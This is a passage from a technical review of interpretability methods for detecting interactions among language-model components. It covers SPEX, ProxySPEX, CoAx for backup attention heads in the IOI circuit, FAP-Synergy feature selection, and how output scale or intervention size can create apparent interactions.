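| OR | ¾ | ¼ | ¼ | −¼ |
| Sum | ½ | ¼ | ¼ | 0 |
| Exclusive-or | ½ | 0 | 0 | −½ |

These coefficients are rescaled Banzhaf indices. The coefficient for a single component is half its Banzhaf value, and the coefficient for a pair is a quarter of the pair's Banzhaf interaction index.

The advantage of this expansion is that its products are uncorrelated when each component is on or off at random with equal probability. The variance of the output is then the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the constant. For an AND of two components, the single terms account for two thirds of the variance and the pair term for one third. For exclusive-or, the pair term accounts for all of it. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) chose the Fourier expansion for *SPEX* because small errors in the measured outputs remain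 small in its coefficients. The terms I(T) of the earlier expansion can amplify such errors.

To make the search feasible, they assume that only a few coefficients are large (sparsity) and that most of the large ones belong to small groups (low order). Whether a function is sparse depends on the expansion. An AND of k components has one term in the earlier expansion but 2^k terms of size 2^−k in the Fourier expansion. Parity of k components has one Fourier term plus a constant, but 2^k − 1 terms in the earlier expansion.

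Kang and colleagues report that only about 10^−100 percent of the coefficients in their fitted functions are non-zero. The figure is so small mostly because there are so many coefficients, one for each possible group. For a 400-word input, even a billion non-zero coefficients would be a smaller share. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports a more informative result, that about 200 terms predicted a model's output on film reviews and image captions as well as a much longer list did.

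### SPEX: designed ablations

SPEX ablates carefully designed subsets, so that an algorithm can decode the large terms from the outputs. It works in three stages.

The first stage sorts the terms into a small number of sums. In an example with eight switches, each component is connected to a random selection of them and is on when an odd number of its switches are on. This takes one run for each of the 256 switch settings, and a Fourier transform of the outputs gives 256 sums. Each term of the full expansion contributes to exactly one sum. If 200 terms are large, about 46% of them will be the only large term in their sum.

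The second stage identifies the members of each isolated term. SPEX repeats the 256 runs with a chosen set of components flipped, which reverses a term's sign exactly when the set contains an odd number of the term's members. If each term had only one member, seven such sets would identify it among 100 components, one set for each binary digit of its number. For groups of up to about five, SPEX chooses the sets using an error-correcting code, a tool for recovering messages from noisy transmissions. This requires about 5 × log₂(n) sets for n components.

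In the third stage, SPEX repeats the procedure with two more random wirings. With 200 large terms, about 84% will be isolated in at least one of the three. Once SPEX has decoded a term, it can subtract its contribution from other sums and try again to decode what remains.

The total is about 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂(n) runs, or roughly 25,000 for 100 components and 38,000 for 1,000, so it grows slowly with the number of components. Butler and colleagues give about 20,000 for 100 inputs. The method depends on sparsity, because with 2,000 large terms instead of 200, almost none would be isolated in any sum. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail without sparsity, and they leave its theoretical analysis to future work.

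### ProxySPEX: random ablations and trees

ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many runs, because it also assumes hierarchy, meaning that the smaller groups within an important group tend to be important too. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on random subsets, keeping each component with probability one half. Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times n log₂(n) subsets, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 components.
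2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. A decision tree repeatedly splits the runs by whether one component is on, and predicts one output for each final group of runs. Boosting adds up hundreds or thousands of trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left.
3. Convert the trees into Fourier terms and keep the largest.
4. If cross-validation shows an improvement, refit the coefficients of those terms to the original runs.

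The conversion in step 3 is exact. Suppose a tree splits on A, and its branches have expansions G (A off) and H (A on). The whole tree's expansion is then (G + H)/2 + x_A(H − G)/2. For an AND of A and B, G is 0, and the A-on branch splits on B, so H is ½ + ½x_B. The whole expansion is therefore ¼ + ¼x_A + ¼x_B + ¼x_A x_B, as in the table.

### Results on input features

Almost all tests of SPEX and ProxySPEX mask parts of the input, such as words, sentences or patches of an image, rather than ablating internal components. The main score is the share of output variance that the fitted terms explain on new random subsets. Kang and colleagues found that SPEX improved this score by up to about 20% over first-order methods on long inputs. ProxySPEX scored about 15% to 25% higher than a first-order regression, and kept improving with more runs after the regression levelled off. Including the time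 to fit the trees, ProxySPEX was about three times as fast as SPEX on film reviews and five times as fast on image captions.

This is good evidence that interactions between input features help predict a model's output on random subsets, but weaker evidence that the methods identify the right groups. On a question-answering dataset, Kang and colleagues compared the groups SPEX found with the sentences people had marked as necessary for the answer. SPEX recovered more of these sentences than other interaction indices did. But *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the annotations are a flat list, which doesn't match the structured interactions SPEX produces. A group gets a perfect score if all its members are on the list, whether or not they interact.

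A test on a trick question went further by changing the words that SPEX had identified. GPT-4o mini usually gave the wrong answer to a harmless version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the people. SPEX found a four-way interaction between the two instances of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, report that replacing "trolley" with a synonym made little difference, but replacing all four words nearly eliminated the errors. They call the interaction a synergy. However, if the error required all four words, replacing "trolley" should have prevented it. The result fits redundancy better, since either "trolley" or the pair "pulling" and "lever" may be enough to trigger the error. That pair might also account for the whole effect, which replacing only those two words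 would test.

The evidence for hierarchy also comes from inputs. Butler and colleagues ran SPEX on 20 samples from the film-review and image-captioning tasks until it explained more than 90% of the variance. They then took the largest terms and listed every group that could be made by removing one member from a term. On average, over 80% of these smaller groups were also among the largest terms. SPEX does not assume hierarchy, so it could have found large terms without large subsets if such terms were common.

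But the measure can be high even when the interactions are not hierarchical. Single components almost always score 100%, because removing the only member leaves the empty group, which is normally on the list. In an example from the paper, the list consists of the empty group, A, B and the pair AC. It scores 87.5%, although AC is the only interaction and C is not on the list. If four fifths of the largest terms were single components, the score would be at least 80% regardless of the interactions.

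The smaller groups in a hierarchical Fourier expansion also may not do anything on their own. An AND of three components has three pair terms of size ⅛, although no pair can produce the output without the third component. These terms appear because the third component is on in half the runs.

### Attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They studied three groups of layers separately (1–3, 14–16 and 30–32), each with 96 heads. For each group, they ran the model with 5,000 random subsets of heads and measured its accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. Each run took about 1.7 seconds, so each group took about two and a half hours on one GPU.

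They used the fitted terms to choose which heads to keep, then tested the pruned models on the other 111 questions. ProxySPEX led to higher accuracy than a first-order regression or the best of 5,000 random subsets at every pruning level and in all three groups. Butler and colleagues noted in 2026 that pruning could even make the model better at the task. These consistent results suggest that interaction terms help in choosing heads, though with only 111 questions, the sampling error is about 4 percentage points at an accuracy of 75%.

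The study also measured how much of the variance came from interactions. Heads in the early layers contributed mostly independently, but interactions mattered more in later layers, especially between heads in the same layer.

Some of these interactions could come from the way the researchers ablated heads. After setting the removed heads to zero, they multiplied the layer's attention output by the total number of heads divided by the number kept. If all 32 heads in a layer contribute the same amount, this rescaling keeps their total constant, so removing any one of them changes nothing. The heads would look like backups for one another even though the model only adds their outputs. The researchers rescaled all three groups in the same way, so rescaling alone doesn't explain why interactions increased with depth. Using accuracy as the output measure can also create interactions.

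The study could not detect interactions between distant layers, because all heads outside the chosen group stayed on. The IOI circuit in GPT-2-small, for example, depends on heads spread over many layers.

### Faster estimators

Later methods mostly speed up the calculation or make better use of each run. Their published tests cover inputs rather than internal components, so their accuracy on attention heads or SAE features is unknown.

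ProxySHAP, a method from Thies and colleagues, fits boosted trees as ProxySPEX does, but it computes interaction indices directly from the trees' leaves, which is orders of magnitude faster than going through Fourier terms. It can also apply a sampling formula to the trees' prediction errors to estimate interactions that the trees missed. Across 54 datasets, its error was lower than that of ProxySPEX when runs were few, and lower than that of KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression method, when runs were plentiful. In many of the tabular tests, the model under study was also made of boosted trees, which could favour a tree-based method, but ProxySHAP kept its advantage on language models, vision models and others that are not tree-based.

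The correction for missed interactions is less useful at higher orders because its variance grows roughly as n^(k−1) divided by the number of runs, where n is the number of components and k is the interaction order. Thies and colleagues recommend it for fewer than 30 components, or when the number of runs is much larger than n^(k−1). For triples among 96 heads, n^(k−1) is 9,216, so the 5,000 runs of the Llama study would be too few. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), a method for graph-structured data, avoids sampling estimators partly because their variance grows with interaction order.

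Other methods replace the trees with a tensor network, which stores a table of 2^n coefficients as a product of much smaller tables. In *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2025) fit one to about 250 model runs, then compute the indices from it in a few milliseconds. They report that this is 25 to 1,000 times faster than KernelSHAP-IQ at comparable accuracy. The next table compares the estimated indices with the exact ones on a diabetes dataset with ten inputs. The score is cosine similarity, where 1 means the two lists are proportional.

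| Interaction order | Tensor network | KernelSHAP-IQ, 100 runs | KernelSHAP-IQ, 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single inputs | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| Pairs | 0.637 | 0.498 | 0.633 |
| Triples | 0.143 | 0.085 | 0.175 |

The tensor network is fast, but neither method recovers the triples. A shortage of runs can't fully explain this failure, since testing every combination of ten inputs takes only 1,024 runs. The true triple values may be so small that minor errors dominate them. Small tensor networks can also fit single effects well while missing interactions. In a test on artificial functions, a network of rank 3 (a measure of its size) explained 96% of the variation in single effects but 74% in triples. A rank 6 network explained more than 99% of the variation in each.

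*TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses tensors to calculate exact Faith-Shap scores up to 280 times faster than the standard formula, with errors around 10^−14. But the method needs the model's output for every combination of inputs, which limits it to about 25 inputs. With 20 inputs, the calculation takes about 8 seconds, but collecting the 1,048,576 outputs would take about 21 days at 1.7 seconds per run, as in the Llama study.

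### Large ANDs fade and parities vanish

A tree splits each set of runs on the component that best predicts the output on its own in that set. It can therefore find an interaction only if at least one member of the group is detectable on its own. For an AND of k components, this is difficult when k is large because each member's single term is only 2^−k.

The next table applies this to the 5,000 runs of the Llama study, assuming that the rest of the model makes the output vary with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the AND's full effect. The chance error in each single term is then about 0.014.

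| Components in the AND | Single term of each | Single term ÷ chance error | Runs with the AND on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 18 | 1,250 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 9 | 625 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 2.2 | 156 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.07 | 5 |

ANDs of two or three members are easy to find. The members of an AND of five would not stand out, because the largest chance result among 96 heads is typically more than 2.5 times the error, and an AND of ten is undetectable. Each added member halves the single term, so detecting that term takes four times as many runs. A tree's first split is the hardest. After the tree has split on one member of an AND of k, the rest form an AND of k − 1 in the runs where that member is on, so their single terms double while the chance error grows by only about 40%.

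The same numbers apply to an OR, except that the last column becomes the number of runs with every member off. Ablating random subsets can therefore find two or three interchangeable backups, which ablating one component at a time would miss, but it would have difficulty finding a group of ten heads in which any one is enough.

Parity is harder still, because all its single terms are zero. Suppose the output is the exclusive-or of A and B. Splitting on A would reveal B, and vice versa, but before either split, neither looks better than an irrelevant component. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian, 2024) proves that in this situation, the number of samples greedy trees need grows exponentially with the number of components. The same is true of random forests and other ensembles of greedily grown trees.

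Their condition for avoiding this problem, which is weaker than full hierarchy, is that the function's terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new component. For example, x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ meets the condition even though it has no pair terms. If a function meets it, and its coefficients don't happen to cancel, the number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of components. An exhaustive search for the best tree would need only that many samples even for parity, so the data contain enough information to find a parity that a greedy search misses.

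A component can be hard to find even if its effects don't cancel out exactly. Tan and colleagues show that a search that depends on a single term of size α needs at least on the order of 1/α² samples. Butler and colleagues also confirmed in a simulation that boosted trees perform poorly on a function with ten random groups of five and no smaller terms. SPEX is better suited to such functions, since a parity of up to five components is one large term. But an AND of ten components is difficult for SPEX too, because it consists of 1,024 tiny terms.

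Changing the share of components ablated can make large groups easier to find. If each component is on with probability q, switching on one member of an AND of k components raises the output by q^(k−1) on average. For an AND of ten, the average increase is 0.002 when q is 0.5 but 0.39 when q is 0.9. For an OR of k components, it is (1 − q)^(k−1), so ORs become easier to find when more components are off.

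*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence from attention heads, which it scores by ablating many at once, usually 75% of them. When more than 50% of the heads were ablated at a time, the method needed fewer heads to reach the same faithfulness and completeness than when a smaller share was ablated. We would expect this if many of the heads can compensate for one another's removal.

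Thies and colleagues instead sample all subset sizes equally often, which includes very small and very large subsets. The average effect of one member of an AND or OR of k components is then its Shapley value, 1/k, so for a group of ten it is 0.1 rather than 0.002. But the sampling also correlates the components' states, so that when one is on, the others are more likely to be on too, and even irrelevant components can appear to predict the output. The sampling also doesn't help with an exclusive-or of two components, whose Shapley values are zero.

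## If part of a circuit is known, how can its hidden partners be found?

Testing random subsets of components can reveal interacting groups without any prior knowledge of the circuit, but it works poorly for large groups. Often, standard methods have already found some of the components behind a behaviour. Researchers can then test every other component against the known ones, which takes a few runs per candidate instead of a search over all groups. Conditional co-ablation (CoAx) does this to find backups, which are components whose effect grows when the known part is removed. FAP-Synergy does it to find features that contribute more when a known feature is present.

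### Measuring each candidate twice

Gong and colleagues call the known part S. CoAx has four steps:

1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
2. Ablate each candidate alone and record how the logits change.
3. Ablate all of S together and record the new logits.
4. Ablate each candidate along with S, and record how the logits change from those in step 3.

A candidate's score is the size of its effect in step 4 minus the size of its effect in step 2. A backup therefore scores highly, while a component whose effect is the same size in both steps scores zero, even if that effect is large.

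The size of an effect is a variance. If v_i is the change in the logit of token i, and p_i is the probability the intact model gives that token, the size is

the sum of p_i (v_i − v̄)² over the vocabulary, where v̄ is the sum of p_i v_i,

averaged over prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit gives zero, as it should, because softmax ignores such shifts. For small changes, half of this number approximates the KL divergence from the intact output. The measure covers the whole vocabulary, so researchers don't need to know the right answer.

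The number of runs grows linearly with the number of candidates, because each candidate needs two runs of its own and the runs in steps 1 and 3 are shared. With 141 candidate heads and the three primary name-movers of the IOI circuit as S, CoAx takes 283 runs in addition to the intact run. Measuring the pair interaction of every candidate with every member of S would take 567. Separating all the interaction orders would take 1,135, and this number roughly doubles with each member added to S. On one GPU with 48 prompts, CoAx took about 6 seconds for GPT-2-small and 6 minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B.

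### Why the intact model is not enough

Gong and colleagues prove that scores from the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. The proof is an example. Let q be 1 if S is present and 0 if it is removed, let b be the activation of a backup, and let n be the activation of an irrelevant component. Both activations are 1, and the output is

q + (1 − q)b,

which is the OR of q and b. In the intact model q is 1, so the gradient is zero for both components, and ablating either one leaves the output at 1. Any score that depends only on a component's own activation, gradient and ablation effect must therefore be the same for both. With S removed, the output is simply b. Ablating the backup now lowers it from 1 to 0, while ablating the other component still does nothing.

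The proof covers only scores computed for one component at a time. It doesn't rule out finding the backup in the intact model by scoring pairs of components, since the cross derivative of an OR is not zero there.

A second result links the change in a candidate's effect to the interaction terms defined earlier, here computed from removals. Since these terms sum to the joint effect, removing the candidate u along with S adds every term that contains u. One of these is u's single effect, and the others are its interactions with members of S. If S consists of s and t, u's effect changes by

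I(us) + I(ut) + I(ust).

CoAx thus captures the sum of interactions of every order without measuring them separately, but interactions of opposite sign can cancel. Suppose the output is (s OR u) AND t, so u backs up s but both need t. If S contains only s, removing it makes the output depend on u. If S contains both s and t, removing them already turns the output off, so u's effect stays at zero. Its pair term with s is 1, and the triple term of −1 cancels it. CoAx can therefore miss a backup if S includes something the backup depends on. In the IOI circuit, this could happen if S contained the S-inhibition heads, whose output determines which name the name-movers ignore.

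The score also compares the sizes of effects and ignores their direction. A candidate whose effect reverses from +1 to −1 when S is removed scores zero, even though it interacts strongly with S. If a candidate and S form an AND, removing S eliminates the candidate's effect, so its score is negative. The bottom of the list should therefore contain components that work only when S is present, but Gong and colleagues use only the top.

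### Recovering the backup name-movers

The main test is whether CoAx ranks the eight documented backup name-movers above the other 133 candidate heads. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a head randomly chosen from the other 133. A random ranking scores 0.5.

| Measure of effect | Intact model | Primaries removed | Difference between the two |
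|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 (CoAx) |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| Attribution patching with GradDrop | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |

Comparing the model before and after removing the primaries matters far more than how the effects are measured. Even plain attribution patching, which can barely detect backups in the intact model, scores 0.911 when researchers apply it in both states and subtract the results. This takes two forward and two backward passes instead of 283 runs, but it requires knowing the right and wrong answers. Higher-order interactions add little here, since the sum of the pair terms alone scores 0.927.

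Despite an AUC of 0.941, CoAx ranks only four of the eight backups among its first eight heads and about six in its first twenty. One reason is that the score subtracts squared effects, so a head whose effect grows from 1 to 1.1 scores higher (0.21) than a dormant head whose effect grows from 0 to 0.4 (0.16). Dividing the two sizes instead of subtracting them raises the AUC to 0.984 and puts all eight backups in the first twenty. Gong and colleagues still subtract by default, partly because dividing by a nearly zero effect is unstable.

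The labels may also favour CoAx, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by knocking out the name-movers, as CoAx does. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list without removing anything. They selected heads that attend to the right name and can copy it, but contribute little to the answer in the intact model. Three of the five heads on this list are documented backups. CoAx scored 0.983 on the list, and single ablation scored 0.444.

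Co-activation, which uses only the intact model, came close, scoring 0.93 on the documented backups. It ranks heads by how closely the size of their output follows that of the primaries from prompt to prompt. But all eight backups are in the last three layers, and co-activation tends to favour late heads. Among only the heads in those layers, co-activation scored 0.776 and CoAx scored 0.909.

CoAx also depends on removing the right heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the primaries in depth, damage to the IOI margin and change to the output distribution. Using these sets as S gave an average AUC of about 0.40 on new prompts, compared with about 0.94 for the real primaries, so the backups don't respond to just any disturbance of that size. One correct head is enough, since using the strongest primary alone gives 0.94. Including wrong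 heads does more harm than leaving out correct ones. Adding one head from outside the circuit to the three primaries lowers the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowers it to 0.74.

### Do the selected heads carry the repair?

A method could match the labels without finding the heads that compensate for the loss. Gong and colleagues ran three further tests on the top eight heads from each method:

- **Freezing:** with the primaries removed, hold the eight heads at their intact outputs, as in the earlier test of the documented backups, and measure the loss of margin.
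- **Incompleteness:** add the eight heads to a circuit that lacks the backups. Then remove the primaries from both the circuit and the full model, and compare how far the two margins fall. A gap of zero means they respond alike.
- **Knockout:** remove the primaries and the eight heads, and compare the margin on each prompt with the result of removing the primaries and the documented backups.

| Top eight heads from | Documented backups included | Margin lost by freezing | Incompleteness (0.47 before) | Distance from documented knockout |
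|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documented list | 8 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0 |
| CoAx | 4 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Ablation effect after removal only | 1 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| Co-activation | 3 | 1.97 | 0.40 | 1.79 |
| GradDrop, intact model | 0 | 1.36 | 0.31 | 2.70 |
| Random choice | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.24 |

CoAx does well on all three tests, but none of them establishes that it has found the backups. Freezing the GradDrop heads reduces the margin more than freezing CoAx's heads, although no GradDrop head is a documented backup. The set with the lowest incompleteness contains only one documented backup, because this test compares only the fall in the margin, and different heads can produce the same fall. Gong and colleagues accept that neither the freezing test nor the incompleteness test identifies the backups on its own, and they rely on the knockout comparison for that.

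In the knockout comparison, CoAx is the closest of the methods in the table, but its distance of 0.99 is large given that the documented knockout lowers the margin by only 1.30. Randomly chosen heads are not much further away, at 1.24. CoAx has a clearer advantage over random heads on whole output distributions, with a KL divergence of 0.17 against 0.47.

The documented list is also an imperfect standard. Freezing CoAx's heads reduces performance more than freezing the documented backups, so some of the four undocumented heads in its selection probably help compensate. This fits the earlier finding that about half of the compensation comes from outside the list.

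### Beyond the name-movers

No other circuit has documented backups to test against, so Gong and colleagues measured how much repair each candidate does. They removed a known set of heads, froze one candidate at a time, and measured the resulting damage. They tested four kinds of known head, with three prompt forms each. CoAx's ranking agreed with this measure in 11 of the 12 cases, but only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.12. Agreement was strongest for name-movers (0.20) and induction heads (0.19), and almost absent for duplicate-token heads (0.03).

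They also tested induction in eight other models, using repeated sequences of random tokens. They took each model's four strongest induction heads as S, used each method to choose ten more heads, and removed all fourteen. The next table gives the damage as a multiple of the damage from removing S plus ten random heads, averaged over model families. The last column leaves out Qwen2.5-7B, where CoAx and both forms of attribution patching did about 22 times the damage of the random choice.

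| Ten heads from | All six families | Without Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| CoAx | 6.70 | 3.55 |
| GradDrop, intact model | 6.86 | 3.76 |
| Attribution patching, intact model | 6.59 | 3.43 |
| Single ablation, intact model | 4.20 | 4.41 |
| Next-strongest induction heads | 3.75 | 3.77 |
| Co-activation | 2.63 | 2.86 |

CoAx beat the random choice in all eight models. But GradDrop, which never removes S, did slightly better than CoAx on average, and so did ordinary single ablation when Qwen is excluded. The test scores methods by total damage, which any important head can cause, whether or not it is a backup. Gong and colleagues rejected total damage as a criterion in the IOI knockout test for this reason. So almost all the evidence that conditioning on a known part helps to find backups comes from one circuit in GPT-2-small.

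### Rescuing features below the cutoff

In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) aim to keep only the few features that matter for a task, because explaining a feature with a language model costs money. Their features come from a cross-layer transcoder. It is related to the SAE, but its features write directly into several later layers. On a typical prompt, 4,000 to 5,000 features are active.

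The basic method, feature attribution patching (FAP), applies attribution patching to everything a feature writes into later layers. It keeps the K features with the largest scores on each prompt, counting a feature separately at each token where it is active. Like other first-order methods, it can drop a feature that matters mainly in combination with others.

FAP-Synergy rescores the features near the cutoff. It divides the candidates into a core, which it keeps, and a boundary, from which it fills the remaining places. For each boundary feature, it samples eight core features as partners and computes the interaction with each, starting from the corrupted state and measuring how much of the behaviour the features restore. It takes the median of the eight interactions, divides it by the partners' typical single effect, and sets negative results to zero. It then adds three times the result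 to the feature's standardised FAP score.

One rescued feature is the detector, described earlier, for words beginning with J. It fell just below the cutoff but was restored because of its synergy with core features, such as the one for given names.

FAP-Synergy sets negative values to zero, so it ignores redundancy by design. Chen, He and Mesgarani do this so that a redundant feature never falls below its original score. The method therefore does not raise a feature's score for being a backup, nor does it penalise near-duplicates that take up two places when only a few features can be selected. When the researchers patched features one at a time, only about 185 features per prompt in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had any effect, which they attribute to redundancy. If they are right, FAP-Synergy discards the more common kind of interaction in these models.

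A feature's median synergy across its eight sampled partners is zero unless it interacts with at least four of them. The method therefore favours features that interact with many others and will usually miss one that depends on a single specific partner.

Each cell in the next table gives the KL divergence between the original model and a version restricted to the kept features, first for FAP and then for FAP-Synergy. Lower values are better.

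| Model and task | 50 features | 100 features | 200 features | Standard deviation across prompts, 50 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 1.33 → 1.22 | 1.13 → 1.12 | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.60 → 0.56 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 0.91 → 0.82 | 0.74 → 0.73 | 0.52 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.42 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, docstrings | 0.78 → 0.74 | 0.69 → 0.68 | 0.53 → 0.53 | 0.15 → 0.14 |
| Gemma-2-2B, docstrings | 0.41 → 0.40 | 0.36 → 0.36 | 0.30 → 0.29 | 0.11 → 0.11 |

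At 50 features, the gain on IOI is about a fifth of the standard deviation across prompts, but it is unlikely to be chance because the averages cover 2,000 prompts. The gain is 0.01 or less at 100 features and almost zero by 200, because a larger budget already includes most of the features that synergy would add. The tuning experiment, which used 100 features on 500 separate prompts, lowered the divergence by only 0.001.

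The gain at 50 features is useful in practice because FAP needs 75 features to do as well on IOI. FAP-Synergy therefore saves 25 explanations per prompt, worth about 60 cents at the paper's prices. But the gain is weaker evidence that interactions matter. Ranking features by patching them one at a time, with no interaction term, gave 1.26 on Llama and 0.81 on Gemma, close to FAP-Synergy's 1.22 and 0.82, though it took about 200 GPU-hours instead of 24. Reranking the boundary by these exact single effects would show how much of the gain comes from synergy, but Chen, He and Mesgarani do not report such a test.

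### What each method needs and what it misses

| Method | What it needs | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoAx | At least one correct known component, and few wrong ones | Components whose effect grows when the known part is gone | Groups with no known member; backups that still have a substitute; backups that depend on the known part |
| FAP-Synergy | A ranking good enough to supply the core | Features near the cutoff with synergy across much of the core | Redundancy; features far below the cutoff; groups with no member in the core |
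| Random subsets | No known component, but thousands of runs | Small groups anywhere among the chosen components | Large ANDs and ORs; parities, if the search uses trees |

CoAx can miss backups that still have a substitute, which is a serious gap. Suppose any one of A, B and C is enough to produce the output, and only A is known. With A removed, also removing B has no effect because C covers for it, and the same is true of C because of B, so both score zero. An interchangeable component can be detected only when every other member of its group is in S. CoAx works on the name-movers because their backups substitute for one another imperfectly, so removing one of the eight still does some damage.

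Researchers could add the backups they find to S and repeat the search. Each further round needs only about one run per candidate, because the effect of removing each candidate alone from the intact model doesn't change. If no candidate's effect grows in a round, the next step would be to remove candidates in pairs, and 141 heads form 9,870 pairs.

Deleting the whole known circuit and searching again avoids testing candidates one by one. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) tried this in four models, using circuits for identifying whether a noun refers to something living. After the original circuit was deleted, the same discovery method (EAP-IG) found no compact replacement that reproduced the behaviour. The paper notes that a larger, more distributed backup could still exist. The test could also miss a compact backup, because deleting the whole circuit removes any early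 components the two share, as in the (s OR u) AND t example.

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, looks for groups with no known member by clustering heads that focus their attention on the same inputs. Xu then ablates each promising cluster and compares the damage with that from ablating random heads. Clusters passed this check in two ordinary models with about a billion parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks, ablating the cluster improved the model's predictions, so co-activation is not enough to confirm a group without an intervention. Xu also used existing labels of what heads do to choose among clusters. The study did not compare the damage from ablating a cluster with the sum of the effects of ablating each head alone, so the heads in a cluster that passes may not interact.

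The weights may offer another starting point. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that backups already respond to the name-movers in the intact model. They moved the output of two name-movers in steps towards its value on a prompt with the names swapped. Seven of the ten later heads they tested responded in a nearly straight line, with no threshold. This is compatible with redundancy, because the backup's effect in the OR from Gong and colleagues' proof is 1 − q, which is also a straight line.

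If these links already exist, researchers might find them without removing anything. Ahmad and colleagues measured how well each head's query weights, which help determine where it attends, match what the name-movers write. They computed this measure without running the model, and across the ten heads it had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the strength of the response. The measure doesn't indicate whether a head supports or opposes the name-movers, and it still requires knowing which heads are the name-movers.

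## When is an apparent interaction an artefact of the test?

The joint effect of two components can differ from the sum of their separate effects even if the components work independently. The difference may come from the output scale, the size of the intervention, the replacement values, a coding error or chance, and there is a separate check for each.

### Output scale

If two components each add 2 to log-odds that start at −4, their effects are additive in log-odds but, as in the earlier example, synergistic in probability. Together they raise the probability by 0.48, while their separate gains sum to 0.20. The excess arises because the curve that converts log-odds to probabilities is steeper near 0 than near −4.

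Suppose the output is g(x), and components A and B add a and b to x. For small a and b, the interaction is about g″(x) × a × b, where g″ is the second derivative of g. False interactions of this kind grow with the product of the two effects, so they are largest between the components that matter most on their own.

Measuring accuracy can make components with additive effects look like either backups or an AND gate. Suppose A and B each add 2 logits to the right answer's lead, which is 3 logits in the intact model. Removing either leaves a lead of 1, and removing both makes the answer wrong, so they look like perfect backups. If the intact lead is 1, removing either already makes the answer wrong and removing both doesn't reduce accuracy further, so they look like an AND gate.

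Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found that GPT-2-small scored 99.5% on copying a word sequence and 0% on addition, where accuracy could not fall any further. The log-probability of the right answer averaged −0.83 on copying and −7.44 on addition, so it could still fall with further damage on both tasks.

Log-probability detects effects better than accuracy, but it isn't additive either, because it flattens out as the model becomes confident. Suppose the correct answer leads its only rival by 4 logits, and two ablations each reduce that lead by 2. Each ablation alone lowers the log-probability by 0.109, but together they lower it by 0.675, about three times the sum of their separate effects. KL divergence isn't additive either, since it grows roughly with the square of small changes in the logits. If two ablations cause the same small shift in the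 logits, and these shifts add, their joint KL divergence is about twice the sum of the separate ones.

The simplest check is to repeat the calculation on logit differences. Ahmad and colleagues use raw logits partly because a softmax would make each effect depend on the rest of the vocabulary. Layer normalisation can still make effects on the logits nonlinear, but it explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined.

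If A has an effect only when B is off, as in an OR, no strictly increasing transformation of the output can remove the interaction, because it can't turn a zero effect into a non-zero one. The same is true of an AND, and of any pair in which one component reverses the other's effect. But if A raises the output whether or not B is on, and B does the same whether or not A is on, some increasing transformation will make the four outputs additive. Whether such a pair interacts therefore depends on the scale, and a researcher has to justify the choice of scale.

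### Size of the intervention

In *Structure is not mechanism*, Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) studied DNABERT-2, a model trained to fill in hidden parts of DNA sequences. They intervened on ten rows of the feed-forward blocks' output weight matrices, choosing rows that write unusually large values to the residual stream. They measured the model's loss on 256 stretches of the human genome, hiding the same 4,453 tokens in every run.

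Setting one row in layer 9 to zero raised the loss by 0.022, and setting another to zero raised it by 0.006. Setting both to zero raised it by 2.040, so the interaction was +2.01. Halving the rows instead gave an interaction of only +0.05. Because these are removals, a positive interaction means the rows are redundant, in that either one is enough to keep the loss low.

For small interventions on a smooth function, the interaction is roughly proportional to the product of their sizes. Halving both interventions should therefore leave about a quarter of the interaction, or 0.50, but the measured value was a tenth of that. Most of the interaction appears only as the rows approach zero. Tzanakakis and colleagues acknowledge that full ablation can push a model into nonlinear failure.

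Genuine backups can also produce this steep growth, so it doesn't establish that the interaction is an artefact. In the earlier ReLU version of OR, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), x is the sum of two contributions of 1. Halving both contributions lowers x from 2 to 1 but leaves the output at 1, so the interaction at half strength is zero. Removing both lowers the output to 0. A researcher who tests several strengths can at least report the range over which the interaction appears.

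Tzanakakis and colleagues also tested whether pair terms help predict the effects of new combinations of rows. At each strength, they measured 118 combinations of two or more rows, then used 78 to fit the models, 20 to tune them and 20 to test them. They repeated the comparison with 100 random divisions of the same combinations. The table gives the median R² on the test combinations, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than predicting their average effect.

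| Prediction | Half suppression | Full ablation |
|---|---|---|
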